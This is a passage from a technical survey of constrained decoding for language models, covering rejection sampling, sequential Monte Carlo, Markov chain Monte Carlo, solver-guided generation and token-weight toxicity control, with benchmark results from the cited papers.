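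Pass rates vary widely in practice. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for test scripts for the SQLite database, and only 2 of 500 drafts satisfied their grammar, which implies about 250 drafts per valid script. In *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025), the same model translated 1,034 questions into SQL queries and needed an average of 2.06 drafts for each. It answered 57.6 percent of the questions correctly with rejection sampling and 52.5 percent with masking. So when a model already follows a rule about half the time, checking and retrying can give better answers than masking, though the model generates about twice as much text.

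A prompt can further reduce the number of drafts needed. An instruction that raised the pass rate from 9.9 to 90 percent would cut the average from ten drafts to 1.1. It would also change p, so the drafts that pass the filter would keep the relative probabilities the model gives them with the instruction.

Parys and colleagues also reduced the number of rejected drafts. As the model writes a draft, a checker records every next token that would have made a valid output impossible, including tokens the model did not pick. The sampler stores these dead ends in a trie and subtracts their probability from later drafts. This removes only outputs that the filter would have rejected, so the distribution of accepted outputs stays exact. On the SQL questions, the method reduced the average to 1.11 drafts, and 57.8 percent of the answers were correct. On a task that asked for molecules of a given class,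 it needed 183 drafts to find 100 valid molecules, compared with 793 for plain rejection.

The saving depends on drafts failing early and in similar ways, and the refund rule does not make that likely. While the fee is missing, the only forbidden token is the one that ends the text, and ruling it out after one wording does not prevent the same failure in a draft worded differently. Parys and colleagues describe the same weakness with a rule that requires a certain token at position 20, where each failed draft removes only a tiny part of the invalid probability. On one set of SQLite scripts, none of the exact methods produced 100 valid samples from the Qwen models within 2,000 drafts.

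### Why exact look-ahead is intractable

An exact correction would require a sum over all possible continuations, a sum that hidden Markov model guidance only estimates. With gpt-oss's vocabulary and 20 tokens left to write, it has about 10^106 terms. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) points out that the problem arises even for a rule as simple as "the text must end in the word love".

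*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (Pachet and Roy, 2026) proves that no shortcut works for every model that writes from left to right. The proof constructs a model from a logical formula with m true-or-false variables. The model first writes m random bits, which assign a value to each variable. If the assignment makes the formula true, the model stops there. Otherwise it writes one more token before stopping. Every next-token probability is easy to compute, because checking a single assignment is easy.

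Now impose the rule that the text must be exactly m + 1 tokens long, counting the end-of-text token. The probability that this model satisfies the rule is

Z = (number of assignments that make the formula true) / 2^m

Anyone who could compute Z efficiently could therefore count the solutions of any logical formula. This counting problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

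A small automaton can express the length rule, so the difficulty comes from the language model. The model's next token may depend on everything it has written, and no short summary of the prefix is enough to predict the rest. A hidden Markov model avoids this problem because its hidden state summarizes the prefix. The proof covers the worst case and does not show that any particular rule is hard for any particular language model. But it explains why practical methods either keep sampling until a draft is valid, as rejection sampling does, or approximate.

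### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo develops several partial replies, called particles, at once and shifts effort towards those that fit the rule more naturally. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023) applied it to large language models in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. In the version that Loula and colleagues use, each round has three steps, shown here with ten particles in the refund example.

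1. **Propose.** Each particle gets its next token from the masked model. On average, nine particles open with A and one with B. The mask removed nothing at this step, so all ten keep a weight of 1.
2. **Reweight.** At the next token, the sampler multiplies each particle's weight by the share of probability that the mask keeps. The particles that opened with A fall to 0.01 and the one that opened with B to 0.9.
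3. **Resample.** The sampler draws ten new particles from the old ones, with replacement, in proportion to their weights. The single B particle holds 0.9 / (0.9 + 9 × 0.01), or 91 percent of the total, so about nine of the new particles are copies of it.

When exactly one of the ten particles opens with B, a reply picked at random from the new set opens with B 91 percent of the time, which matches the target. But there is a 35 percent chance (0.9^10) that none of the ten opens with B, and resampling can't create one that does. Averaged over all possible splits, the final reply opens with B 61 percent of the time, which is far better than masking's 10 percent but well short of the target.

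*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states that, in general, the average weight is an unbiased estimate of Z for any number of particles, but the distribution of the outputs is biased for any finite number and becomes correct only as that number approaches infinity. The method does not itself prevent unfinished replies, so compliance within a token limit depends on the mask that proposes the tokens.

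If the sampler corrects the weights only once, at the end, the number of particles it needs grows exponentially with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the target and the proposals. In the example, the divergence is 1.8, which gives a factor of e^1.8, or about 6. Ten independent choices of this kind in one reply would raise the factor to more than 60 million. Resampling during generation lets the sampler drop poor particles before these factors multiply. In three of four tasks, Loula and colleagues matched or beat the end-only correction with a tenth of the particles.

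In Loula and colleagues' text-to-SQL experiments with ten particles, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 55.9 percent with masking alone and 59.7 percent after weighting corrected the distortion. The score rose to 62.0 percent when the sampler also resampled and checked that each column in a query belonged to the tables the query used. This check is too slow to run on every token in the vocabulary, but a sampler can apply it to just the particles. In a planning task, the full method scored 41.9 percent, compared with 8.6 percent for masking. The gain came from simulating each plan and resampling on the results, and correcting the distortion made no significant difference. Loula and colleagues call the benefit of the correction modest compared with that of the additional checks.

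Masking can be slow when a rule takes a lot of computation to check. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, draw a token, check only that one, and redraw if it fails. This takes orders of magnitude fewer checks than masking, and the sampler can still compute the weights it needs to correct the distortion.

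### Better proposals and what they cost

Ten particles often fail in the example because the masked model proposes B too rarely. A proposal that accounted for the chance of a valid ending would open with B about 91 percent of the time, so the weights would have little to correct. Dang and colleagues tested this by running sequential Monte Carlo with three proposals: the local mask, the mask that takes the token budget into account, and guidance from a hidden Markov model.

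On function calls in JSON, four particles guided by the largest hidden Markov model did better than 16 with the local mask, getting 70.5 percent of calls correct compared with 69.7 percent. Part of that advantage comes from calls that the local mask left unfinished at the token limit. With two particles, the local mask got 68.2 percent correct. The guided method got 66.5 percent with one particle, 69.2 percent with two and 71.6 percent with 16.

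The SQL results, from 500 questions, show what happens without any correction.

| Proposal | 1 particle | 4 particles | 8 particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local mask | 59.8% | 65.4% | 67.2% |
| Budget mask | 59.0% | 66.8% | 69.0% |
| Hidden Markov model | 56.2% | 67.9% | 69.1% |

With one particle, the probabilistic method was the worst of the three. Its estimates push the language model towards certain tokens, and some of those estimates are wrong. With several particles, the method can detect such errors from the weights and discard them by resampling, but a single particle has no others to be compared with. A developer who wants only one pass through the model may therefore do better with a plain mask. With so few questions, differences of one or two points between the other entries are weak evidence.

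Dang and colleagues measured speed on the function calls, using an H100 graphics processor.

| Method | Milliseconds per token | Relative to unconstrained |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| Local mask | 1.83 | 1.08 |
| Budget mask | 1.86 | 1.10 |
| Hidden Markov model, 1,024 states | 5.26 | 3.11 |
| Hidden Markov model, 4,096 states | 8.23 | 4.87 |
| Hidden Markov model, 16,384 states | 17.30 | 10.2 |

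Preparing the hidden Markov model takes about another two hours of processor time to sample texts, plus 0.2 to 3 hours to fit the model.

These figures make the hidden Markov model hard to justify on SQL. If the same ratios held there and compute grew in proportion to the number of particles, four guided particles would take about 12.4 times as much compute as one unconstrained text and score 67.9 percent. Eight particles with the budget mask would take 8.8 times as much and score 69.0 percent. The budget mask adds only two percentage points to the overhead of the local mask, and it guarantees a finished output.

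### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts with one complete valid reply and repeatedly considers replacing it. In the algorithm that Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues propose, the sampler cuts the current reply x at some point, keeps the part before the cut and has the masked model write a new ending. It then moves to the resulting reply y with probability

min(1, p(y) · q(x | y) / (p(x) · q(y | x)))

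where q(y | x) is the probability of proposing y from x. The unknown Z would appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The rule favors replies that are likely under the original model and compensates for those that the mask proposes too often.

Suppose that the sampler always cuts at the beginning, so that each proposal is a new masked reply. If the current reply opens with A and the proposal opens with B, the sampler always accepts the proposal. If the current reply opens with B and the proposal opens with A, it accepts with probability 0.01 / 0.9, or about one time in 90. The chain therefore soon leaves A and rarely returns. With each step, the gap between the probability that the current reply opens with B and the target of 91 percent shrinks by 11 percent.

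As long as the mask guarantees finished outputs, every reply in the chain satisfies the rule, so the sampler can stop at any time. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues also prove that the distribution approaches p(x | C) without ever moving further from it, though after any finite number of steps it is still an approximation.

The refund example allows a direct comparison with the other methods at equal numbers of drafts. A draft is one particle in sequential Monte Carlo, and either the initial reply or one proposal in the Markov chain.

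| Drafts | Opens with B: sequential Monte Carlo | Opens with B: Markov chain | Opens with B: rejection sampling | No valid reply: rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 91% | 90% |
| 10 | 61% | 63% | 91% | 35% |
| 50 | 89% | 91% | 91% | 0.5% |

Rejection sampling returns either a perfect sample or nothing. The other two methods always return valid output, but its distribution depends on the budget. At a pass rate near 10 percent, a developer who can tolerate an occasional failure gains little from these more elaborate methods. They help mainly with rules that the unaided model almost never satisfies.

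The SQL experiment by Parys and colleagues fits this pattern. Ten steps of Markov chain Monte Carlo produced correct queries 56.9 percent of the time, and a form of sequential Monte Carlo with ten particles did so 56.7 percent of the time. Neither beat plain rejection sampling, which needed a fifth as many drafts.

The Markov chain was more useful on the SQLite scripts, where rejection sampling was impractical. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues gave 100 generated scripts to a fuzzer, a program that mutates test inputs to find bugs. In an hour, the fuzzer covered 33.7 percent of the database's code branches with scripts from ten steps of the chain, compared with 28.3 percent with scripts generated by masking. The variant closest to the target distribution did not cover the most code, so a set of outputs more faithful to the model was not always more useful.

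### Locally constrained resampling

Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, start from an unconstrained draft and repair it as a whole. The procedure has four steps:

1. The language model writes a complete draft, which may break the rule.
2. For each position, the sampler computes how likely every possible token would be there, given all the other tokens in the draft. It then treats the positions as independent, which gives a simple distribution over texts similar to the draft.
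3. The sampler restricts this simple distribution to texts that satisfy the rule and draws one. Independence makes the restriction exact and tractable, as it does for the predictions of a diffusion model.
4. After repeating this for several drafts, the sampler picks one of the repaired texts at random in proportion to its weight.

If d is the draft and y the repaired text, the weight is

w = p(y) · p_y(d) / (p(d) · p_d(y | C))

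where p_d is the simple distribution around d and p_y the one around y. A repaired text gets a high weight if the language model finds it likely, and a lower one if the procedure was bound to propose it anyway.

Ahmed and colleagues prove that every returned text satisfies the rule, however few drafts the sampler uses, but the distribution is correct only in the limit of many drafts. The second step also takes a lot of computation. As written, the algorithm scores every text that differs from the draft in one token. That is about 2.6 million texts for a 20-token draft and Llama 3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens.

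The main experiment tested a ban on a list of swear words and slurs. Llama3-8B continued each prompt several times, and an automatic classifier scored the continuations for toxicity. The unconstrained model produced at least one toxic continuation for 38.3 percent of toxic prompts. A mask that blocked the banned words lowered this to 32.4 percent, and resampling lowered it to 28.0 percent. Fluency, measured with a larger model, was the same for both methods. Both enforce the same list, but the mask acts only when the model is about to write a banned word, and by then the sentence may already be an insult. Resampling weights whole texts, so it favors sentences in which a banned word was unlikely to come up.

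### Learning the correction in advance

All of these samplers repeat their work for every request. Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, instead train a small, simple statistical model once for each grammar. They collect 1,000 unconstrained outputs and record, for every token, the token itself, the state of the grammar checker and whether the finished output was valid. The model learns from these records to predict the chance of a valid output. During generation, the decoder multiplies the probability of each permitted token by that prediction.

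On 14 grammars for logical expressions, the correction brought the output distribution four to five times closer to the target than masking did, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. The simpler version took 2.52 seconds per output, compared with 2.97 for masking alone, probably because it avoided long detours that the mask had forced the model to take. In a pilot test, Markov chain Monte Carlo took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid output. The mask still applies, so the outputs remain valid. However, the errors in the learned predictions are fixed, so more computing time during generation does not bring the distribution any closer to the target.

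The evidence beyond those grammars is limited. The simpler version did better than masking on three of four SQL queries and worse on the fourth, the only one that joined two tables. The training data also has to include valid outputs. At the pass rate of the SQLite scripts, 1,000 unconstrained drafts would contain about four valid ones.

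## Putting a logic solver inside the decoding loop

An automaton is enough for the refund rule, but many business rules relate values to one another, such as a refund and the price the customer paid. The automaton for such a rule can become very large. *FactorSpec* (Su, Xiang and Zhang, 2026) describes a record that first declares some identifiers and can later refer only to those. If it declares 10 of 20 possible identifiers, the automaton needs up to 184,756 states, one for each possible selection.

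Models often break such rules when nothing enforces them. Su and colleagues gave the open model Qwen3-8B 999 trip-planning problems, whose dates had to fit the length of each stay and the direct flights between cities. The model wrote a valid itinerary for 10 percent of them. Telling it which rule it had broken and letting it retry raised this only to 14 percent. Tool calls, whose rules mostly required a value to come from a known list, were much easier, and ordinary masks made 98 to 100 percent of the records valid.

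An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver decides whether some choice of values makes a logical formula true. It can store "the refund is at most the price" as a single formula, however many prices there are. A decoder can call the solver before the model writes each value.

### Feasible domains

Previti, Vandikas and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Guided Generation for Large Language Models*, use the example of configuring a laptop. The output has five fields, and a JSON schema lists the values that each field may take. Three rules connect the fields:

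1. A dedicated graphics card requires the extended battery.
2. An i7 or i9 processor requires at least 16 GB of memory.
3. Memory of 16 GB or more requires the extended battery.

The schema alone would allow an i7 with 8 GB of memory, because both values are on its lists. To prevent this, the solver works out the feasible domain of each field before the model fills it in. Let F be the formula that combines the rules with all the values chosen so far. The feasible domain of a field x is

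dom_F(x) = { v : some complete choice of values makes F true and gives x the value v }

For example, suppose x and y are whole numbers with x + y < 4, 0 < x < 5 and 0 < y < 3. The second condition alone allows x to be anything from 1 to 4. But y is at least 1, so the first condition requires x to be less than 3, and the feasible domain of x is {1, 2}.

Now suppose that a user asks for a gaming laptop.

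| Field | Values in the schema | Feasible domain | Value written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor | i5, i7, i9 | i5, i7, i9 | i7 |
| Memory | 8, 16, 32 GB | 16, 32 GB | 16 GB |
| Graphics | integrated, dedicated | integrated, dedicated | dedicated |
| Disk | 256, 512, 1,024 GB | 256, 512, 1,024 GB | 1,024 GB |
| Battery | standard, extended | extended | extended |

Any of the three processors can be part of a valid laptop, and the model picks the i7. The system adds "processor = i7" to the formula. Rule 2 now excludes 8 GB of memory, so the model can choose only between 16 and 32 GB. The graphics card and the disk are still open. Both remaining memory sizes require the extended battery, so when the system reaches the battery, it writes that value without calling the model. The choice of the i7 determined the battery even though no rule mentions both.

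This procedure guarantees a valid laptop as long as the rules allow one at the start. A value is in the feasible domain only if some valid laptop has that value along with all the values chosen so far. So after the model picks a value, at least one valid laptop is still possible, and that laptop's value for the next field is feasible. This holds at every step, so the system never reaches a dead end. Once it fills the last field, the only laptop still possible is the one it has written, so that laptop is valid. Budgeted masking works on the same principle but uses a table of automaton states instead of a solver.

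The solver has to consider all the rules together. Suppose three deliveries must fall on three different days and only Monday and Tuesday are free. Any two deliveries fit, so a checker that compares them in pairs finds no conflict. Su and colleagues tested arc consistency, a standard local method of this kind. It left 12 to 64 percent of planning records incomplete because it allowed choices that led to a dead end.

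### What the solver costs and saves

Previti and colleagues built this procedure into a tool called SureGen. For each field with more than one feasible value, SureGen calls the model once, with a schema that lists only the feasible values and a prompt that contains the user's request and the values chosen so far. Ordinary masking then enforces the schema, so a developer needs a model service that enforces schemas, but not access to the model's probabilities. The fields could also be the arguments of a tool call, and a system called Agent-C checks tool calls with a solver.

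The main experiment used 89 problems in areas such as product configuration, scheduling and routing, some of them with thousands of variables. It paired the language model gpt-oss-120b with Z3, a widely used SMT solver. Previti and colleagues compared SureGen with a propose-and-reject method, in which the model suggests a value, the solver tests it, and the model tries again if the value fails.

SureGen was faster on most problems and made far fewer calls to the model, partly because some values followed from earlier choices, as the battery did. In the median problem, 51.0 percent of the variables got their values this way. The propose-and-reject method exceeded the 20-minute limit on three problems, and SureGen exceeded it on one of those three. The propose-and-reject method also failed to return values in the required format on four problems with real-valued variables.

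The solver accounted for a median of 1.1 percent of SureGen's running time. But Previti and colleagues chose problems for which it was practical to compute feasible domains repeatedly, so this figure doesn't show how the method performs on harder formulas.

Previti and colleagues also tried the two rival approaches. Rejection sampling, with the solver checking complete configurations, was not competitive in speed or in the number of problems solved. Adding the rules to the prompt did not consistently reduce the number of model calls, and it made the runs slower. They omit the details for lack of space, so the size of the differences is unknown.

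Su and colleagues show that a solver can also be fast enough for a busy server. Their system, FactorSpec, runs the checks on ordinary processors while the graphics processor runs the model. With up to 64 requests at once, it ran at 95 to 107 percent of the speed of XGrammar, which checks only the grammar. The way a developer writes a rule can greatly affect the size of the calculation. Su and colleagues first encoded the rule that a trip visits each city only once as a single table, and the calculation needed up to 22.2 million entries for seven cities. An equivalent version that tracked the cities visited so far needed at most 8,575.

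A solver could also find a valid answer on its own and leave the model only to write it out. Su and colleagues tested this, and every record was valid, but FactorSpec was 1.04 to 1.46 times as fast. On tasks where the reference answer optimised a fixed objective, the solver's records matched it more often than FactorSpec's did. So a developer who can formalise the whole task has little reason to let the model choose. A model is useful for the part that nobody has formalised, such as what makes a laptop good for gaming.

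### When a valid value contradicts the request

Suppose the user instead asks for a laptop with a standard battery. The model fills in the processor first and picks the i7, which the user never mentioned. The rules then allow only the extended battery, so the system writes that. The result obeys all three rules but contradicts the request.

A laptop that met the request did exist. The rules allow 45 configurations, three of which have a standard battery. All three have an i5, 8 GB of memory and integrated graphics, and differ only in the disk. The solver kept the i7 in the feasible domain because it tests only whether some valid laptop remains, regardless of the user's request. Local masking distorts outputs in much the same way.

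SureGen has a second mode that can undo earlier choices, a technique known as backtracking. It works as follows:

1. Before each field, the system asks the model whether at least one of the feasible values fits the request.
2. If the model answers no, the system adds a ban on all of those values to the formula.
3. The system removes earlier choices, the latest first, until some valid configuration is possible again.
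4. It continues from there.

In the example, the model answers that "extended" does not fit a request for a standard battery, so the system bans that value. No laptop with an i7 satisfies the formula once the ban is added, so the system has to undo every choice back to the processor. The ban leaves only the i5, 8 GB, integrated graphics and the standard battery, so the model chooses only the disk.

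If undoing every choice does not help, the system reports that the request conflicts with the rules. Previti and colleagues tested this on 35 problems with requests that no valid configuration could meet, and the system reported the conflict in 33. In the other two, the model did not detect that the feasible values contradicted the request. Without backtracking, SureGen returned a valid configuration every time, with no sign that it had ignored part of the request.

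A second test used requests that a valid configuration might meet. Two language models judged whether each finished configuration contained a value that conflicted with its request.

| Judge | Conflicts without backtracking | Conflicts with backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 92 of 98 | 13 of 98 |
| gpt-5.5 | 90 of 98 | 14 of 98 |

The first judge was the same model that had written the configurations and assessed the feasible values, so the design biased its verdicts towards backtracking. The second judge agreed closely, which makes the improvement more credible. But Previti and colleagues kept only cases where a conflict arose in both modes, so the 92 of 98 result doesn't measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. The problems were also small, with at most 66 variables, compared with up to 3,189 in the main experiment.

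The bans stay in force even after the system changes its earlier choices, which is a drawback. A user might accept an extended battery in a fast laptop but not in a slow one, yet if the model rejects the battery once, the system never offers it again. Previti and colleagues accept this limitation because permanent bans ensure that the search makes progress, and they recommend the method mainly for preferences about one field at a time.

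### Valid plans and correct plans

SureGen can check once per field because it has a fixed list of fields. A plan has no such list, and *SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2025) checks every token instead. It uses an answer set grammar, a grammar with logical conditions attached to its rules. At each step, a logic solver finds the tokens that can extend the text without breaking the grammar or the conditions.

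One of their tests was Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot hand has to stack blocks in a given order. The grammar alone would accept "pick up red, pick up green". Requiring the hand to be empty before it picks up a block rules this out. According to Albinhassan and colleagues, the checks leave 1 to 15 permitted tokens at each step, out of a vocabulary of more than 128,000.

A plan can satisfy every condition and still miss the goal. Suppose red, green and blue blocks are on the table and the goal is a tower with red on blue on green. Putting blue on red and then green on blue is legal, but it builds the wrong tower. SEM-CTRL therefore adds a tree search. The search extends a promising partial plan with a permitted token, completes the plan, and scores the result by its distance from the goal. It uses these scores to choose which partial plan to extend next.

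The share of 50 Blocksworld problems solved shows how much each part contributes.

| Method | Llama 1B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One plan, no constraints | 0% | 30% |
| One plan, with the mask | 6% | 40% |
| Many plans, filtered and ranked | 6% | 66% |
| Many plans with the mask, ranked | 56% | 90% |
| Mask with tree search | 76% | 98% |

The third row shows an output filter with the same maximum number of samples as the tree search. With the larger model, the filter solved far more problems than the mask alone, even though every plan written under the mask was valid. With the smaller model, the filter found a valid plan for only 6 percent of the problems, so it rarely had any valid plans to rank. Combining the two approaches worked best.

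Both the ranking and the search depend on a formula for the distance to the goal, which exists for Blocksworld but usually not for a conversation with a customer.

Prompting alone can also work well on this task. On the full set of 600 problems, Llama 70B with SEM-CTRL solved 96.8 percent, and OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model with no constraints, solved 98.5 percent. The difference was not statistically significant. SEM-CTRL generated 589 tokens per problem, compared with 1,545 for o4-mini, but it spent 36 seconds per problem checking the conditions. In the worst case, checking time grows exponentially.

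### Legal moves and sound proof steps

For some tasks, a special-purpose program can replace a general solver. In the chess experiment in *Logically Constrained Decoding* (Ma and Hu, 2025), a program tracks the board and lists the legal moves. The mask then allows only tokens that continue one of those moves.

Nine open models played against the chess engine Stockfish at five levels of difficulty. Without the mask, 897 of 900 games ended because the model attempted an illegal move, on average after about five moves. With the mask, the models made no illegal moves in 900 games. They still lost 898 of those games and drew the other two, since the mask did not help them choose good moves.

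The 897 failures are weak evidence of what a stronger model could do with a good prompt. The unconstrained models had at most ten tokens for each move and no room to reason, and the largest had 32 billion parameters. Ma and Hu also counted a move as illegal if it was in the wrong notation.

The second task was to prove that n + 1 pigeons do not fit into n holes with one pigeon in each. The models had to use resolution, a rule that derives "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". The checker computes every statement that the rule can derive from those already in the proof, and the mask allows only tokens that continue one of them. Models could also write unconstrained comments, because constraining everything a model writes can weaken its reasoning.

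With two holes, every model completed a proof on every attempt with the mask, and none did in 50 attempts without it. Legal steps help more here than in chess. If the checker also forbids repeats, as Ma and Hu suggest, only finitely many statements can be derived, so a long enough series of legal steps must reach the contradiction that completes the proof.

With three holes, the number of derivable statements became too large for the checker. Ma and Hu then restricted the mask further, so that the model could not lengthen a statement that was already a legal step. This allowed Qwen2.5-7B to complete the proof, but generation slowed as proofs got longer, from 24.7 tokens per second on a proof of 126 statements to 5.5 on one of 627.

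### Partial programs

Program code is harder to check during generation because most of the program does not exist yet. *Type safety*, for instance, requires a program to use each value only in ways that suit its kind, but an expression that looks wrong halfway through may turn out to be fine. *ChopChop* computes a compact description of all the programs that could begin with the text so far, removes those that break the rules, and allows the next token if any programs remain.

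For example, a rule might require a sum to contain only odd numbers and have an even total. After "1+2", the decoder blocks "+" because that would end the number at 2, which is even. It allows another "2" because the model could still write the valid sum "1+221".

In the main test, models wrote 72 short TypeScript programs at each of five sampling temperatures. The table shows how many of the 360 runs produced a program that compiled.

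| Model | Unconstrained | Grammar only | Grammar and types |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 214 | 126 | 274 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 308 | 289 | 339 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 259 | 236 | 319 |

The grammar alone made the results worse, probably because it covered only a small part of TypeScript and blocked programs that would have compiled. Adding the type rules more than made up for this. The remaining failures were runs that did not finish a valid program within the time and length limits. Checking typically added about 50 to 200 milliseconds per token, compared with the 81 milliseconds CodeLlama-13B took to generate a token without it.

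Some of the failures resemble SureGen's forced choices. In one program, the model declared a value as constant and later tried to reduce it. Type checking blocks only the reduction, and by then the model's plan no longer works. Models that got stuck this way often wrote blank lines, comments or nested arithmetic until time ran out. *Generative Compilation* (2026) attributes such problems to constrained decoding removing tokens silently and affecting only what comes afterwards. The paper proposes turning the unfinished program into a complete one, so that an ordinary compiler can check it and report errors while the model is still writing.

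*AGDECODE* (Maghera, Arya and colleagues, 2026) checks how a program would behave when it runs. It works with C, where dividing by zero or using an invalid memory address can crash a program. Suppose the model writes a function that requests memory and immediately stores 16 / num in it. The request may have failed, and num may be zero. Later code cannot repair either mistake, so the decoder should block the line unless an earlier test has ruled out both problems.

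Maghera and colleagues' system, AGDecode, translates the unfinished program into logical formulas, with placeholders for the missing parts, and passes them to the Z3 solver. In one example, the model wrote code that checked that an array existed before reading from it. When they deleted the check, the decoder blocked the bracket that began the read. They give examples of this kind but no overall success rate.

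The checks were often slow. Z3 usually rejected an invalid token within 2 milliseconds, but the median time to confirm a valid one was between 1.1 and 2.0 seconds, depending on the temperature. Between 21.7 and 25.4 percent of checks reached the 5-second limit without an answer.

Unfinished statements complicated the checks more than the length of the program did. If the model has written "i" inside the brackets of an array, the finished index could be "i", "i + 1", "ilist[0]" or any of infinitely many other expressions, and the solver has to reason about all of them. The check is much simpler once the model closes the statement. Maghera and colleagues therefore suggest checking at the end of each statement and going back if the check fails. They had not implemented going back, so when a later check found a mistake, their system could not identify which token to replace.

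### What "guaranteed" means

These systems guarantee only that an output satisfies the formulas in the specification. AGDecode's specification covers invalid pointers, division by zero and uninitialised variables, but it has no full model of the computer's memory, so a program that passes may still misuse memory in other ways. Maghera and colleagues warn that people easily make mistakes when they write such rules by hand. Even a correctly written rule depends on correct facts. For example, a rule that limits refunds to the purchase price gives the wrong limit if the customer's record contains the wrong price.

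The guarantee also depends on the solver returning an answer. When a check times out, the decoder can reject the token, which keeps the guarantee but may block valid text. It can also accept the token, as AGDecode did in its experiments, but the text then remains unverified unless a later check returns an answer.

*ChopChop* addresses a related problem in TypeScript, where no checker for partial programs can detect every dead end without also blocking some valid programs. Its method allows some dead ends and tests the finished program before returning it. In such cases, that final test is an output filter and provides the guarantee, while the checks during generation make success more likely.

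The software that reads the tokens has to be correct too. A token can contain half a word of a programming language, or several symbols, so the decoder has to convert tokens into the units the grammar uses. In *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, Bhat, Dandu and colleagues (2026) give a computer-checked proof that one such decoder allows every valid token and no others. While writing it, they found a bug in the decoder's published design that could let the model end its output partway through a unit. Earlier research had found that several other optimised decoders either let invalid text through or blocked valid text. The proof for the corrected version assumes, among other things, that spaces between units never change the meaning, which may not hold for languages such as Python.

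Even a correct parser connects only some of the text to the solver's variables. SureGen can guarantee that the battery field contains "extended", but if the reply also says "This model comes with our standard battery", the solver has no variable for that claim and cannot block it. *Large Language Model Meets Constraint Propagation* (Bonlarron, De Maria and colleagues, 2025) applies constraint solving to free text, but its rules concern properties of the text itself. To enforce the battery rule in the sentence as well, a program would first have to identify which battery the sentence refers to.

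## Rules about meaning that need a learned judge

The refund rule has the same gap as the battery rule. Its formula uses the predicates refund(i) and fee(j), which are true or false of a given piece of text. An automaton can combine their values without error, but something else has to supply them. A keyword list does this badly because it misses promises such as "We will send your money back" and counts "We do not offer a refund" as a promise. In the second case, the mask keeps the reply going until it mentions a fee for a refund that the customer won't get.

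A longer list doesn't solve this. Adding "money back" would catch the first sentence, but it would also catch "We cannot give you your money back". Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding with Speculative Lookaheads*, give the examples "I can help with a murder" and "I do not support murder", and conclude that a program cannot verify such a constraint. They instead use a learned judge, a model trained on examples to score how well a text satisfies the rule.

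A learned judge is harder to use during decoding than an automaton. An automaton's table shows which states can still lead to acceptance, but a neural classifier only scores the text it is given. Using a classifier to guide decoding therefore requires predicting the finished text's score from a partial text.

### A judge made of token weights

One solution is to make the judge so simple that its expected verdict can be computed. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, give every token v in the vocabulary a weight w(v) between 0 and 1. The estimated probability that a text x has an attribute s, such as being non-toxic, is the product of its tokens' weights:

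p(s | x) = w(x₁) · w(x₂) · … · w(xₙ)

The method, TRACE, combines these weights with the kind of hidden Markov model that Ctrl-G uses. It works as follows:

1. The developer fits the hidden Markov model once, as for Ctrl-G.
2. For each attribute, an existing classifier scores a set of texts. The developer fits the weights so that their products come close to those scores.
3. Before generation, a backward pass computes u_t(z), the expected product of the weights still to come if the hidden state at position t is z.
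4. At each step, the decoder multiplies the language model's probability for each token by the estimated probability that the finished text will have the attribute.

The backward pass starts with a value of 1 at the last position and applies

u_t(z) = Σ_{z′} p(z′ | z) · Σ_v p(v | z′) · w(v) · u_{t+1}(z′)

This is Ctrl-G's recursion with token weights in place of automaton states. In an invented example, the text so far is "You are a", and the language model gives "complete" a probability of 0.6 and "kind" 0.2. "Complete" is harmless, but an insult often follows it, so the estimated chance of a non-toxic text is 0.3 after "complete" and 0.9 after "kind". Multiplying each word's probability by this chance gives 0.18 for both, so the two words become equally likely.

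The fitting step compares the logarithms of the probabilities, because toxic texts are rare and the weights have to be accurate on them. If the weights give a text a 0.5 chance of being non-toxic, the penalty is 2.6 when the classifier gives 0.1 and 0.35 when it gives 0.9.

Weng and colleagues tested TRACE on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, with 25 continuations per prompt. Google's Perspective classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. The table gives the score of each prompt's most toxic continuation, averaged over prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation above 0.5. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, so higher perplexity suggests less fluent writing. Diversity is the share of word pairs that are distinct.

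| Model and method | Worst score | Prompts with toxic text | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.57 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 Large, retrained | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.59 | 0.76 |
| GPT-2 Large, TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.51 | 0.87 |
| GPT-2 Large, TRACE at a stricter setting | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.83 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.359 | 23% | 15.75 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2B, TRACE | 0.189 | 2% | 17.68 | 0.86 |

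The model retrained on pairs of preferred and rejected texts was about as safe as the original model with TRACE, but its writing was more repetitive. TRACE took about 1.1 times as long as ordinary decoding, and fitting the weights for a new attribute took ten seconds or less.

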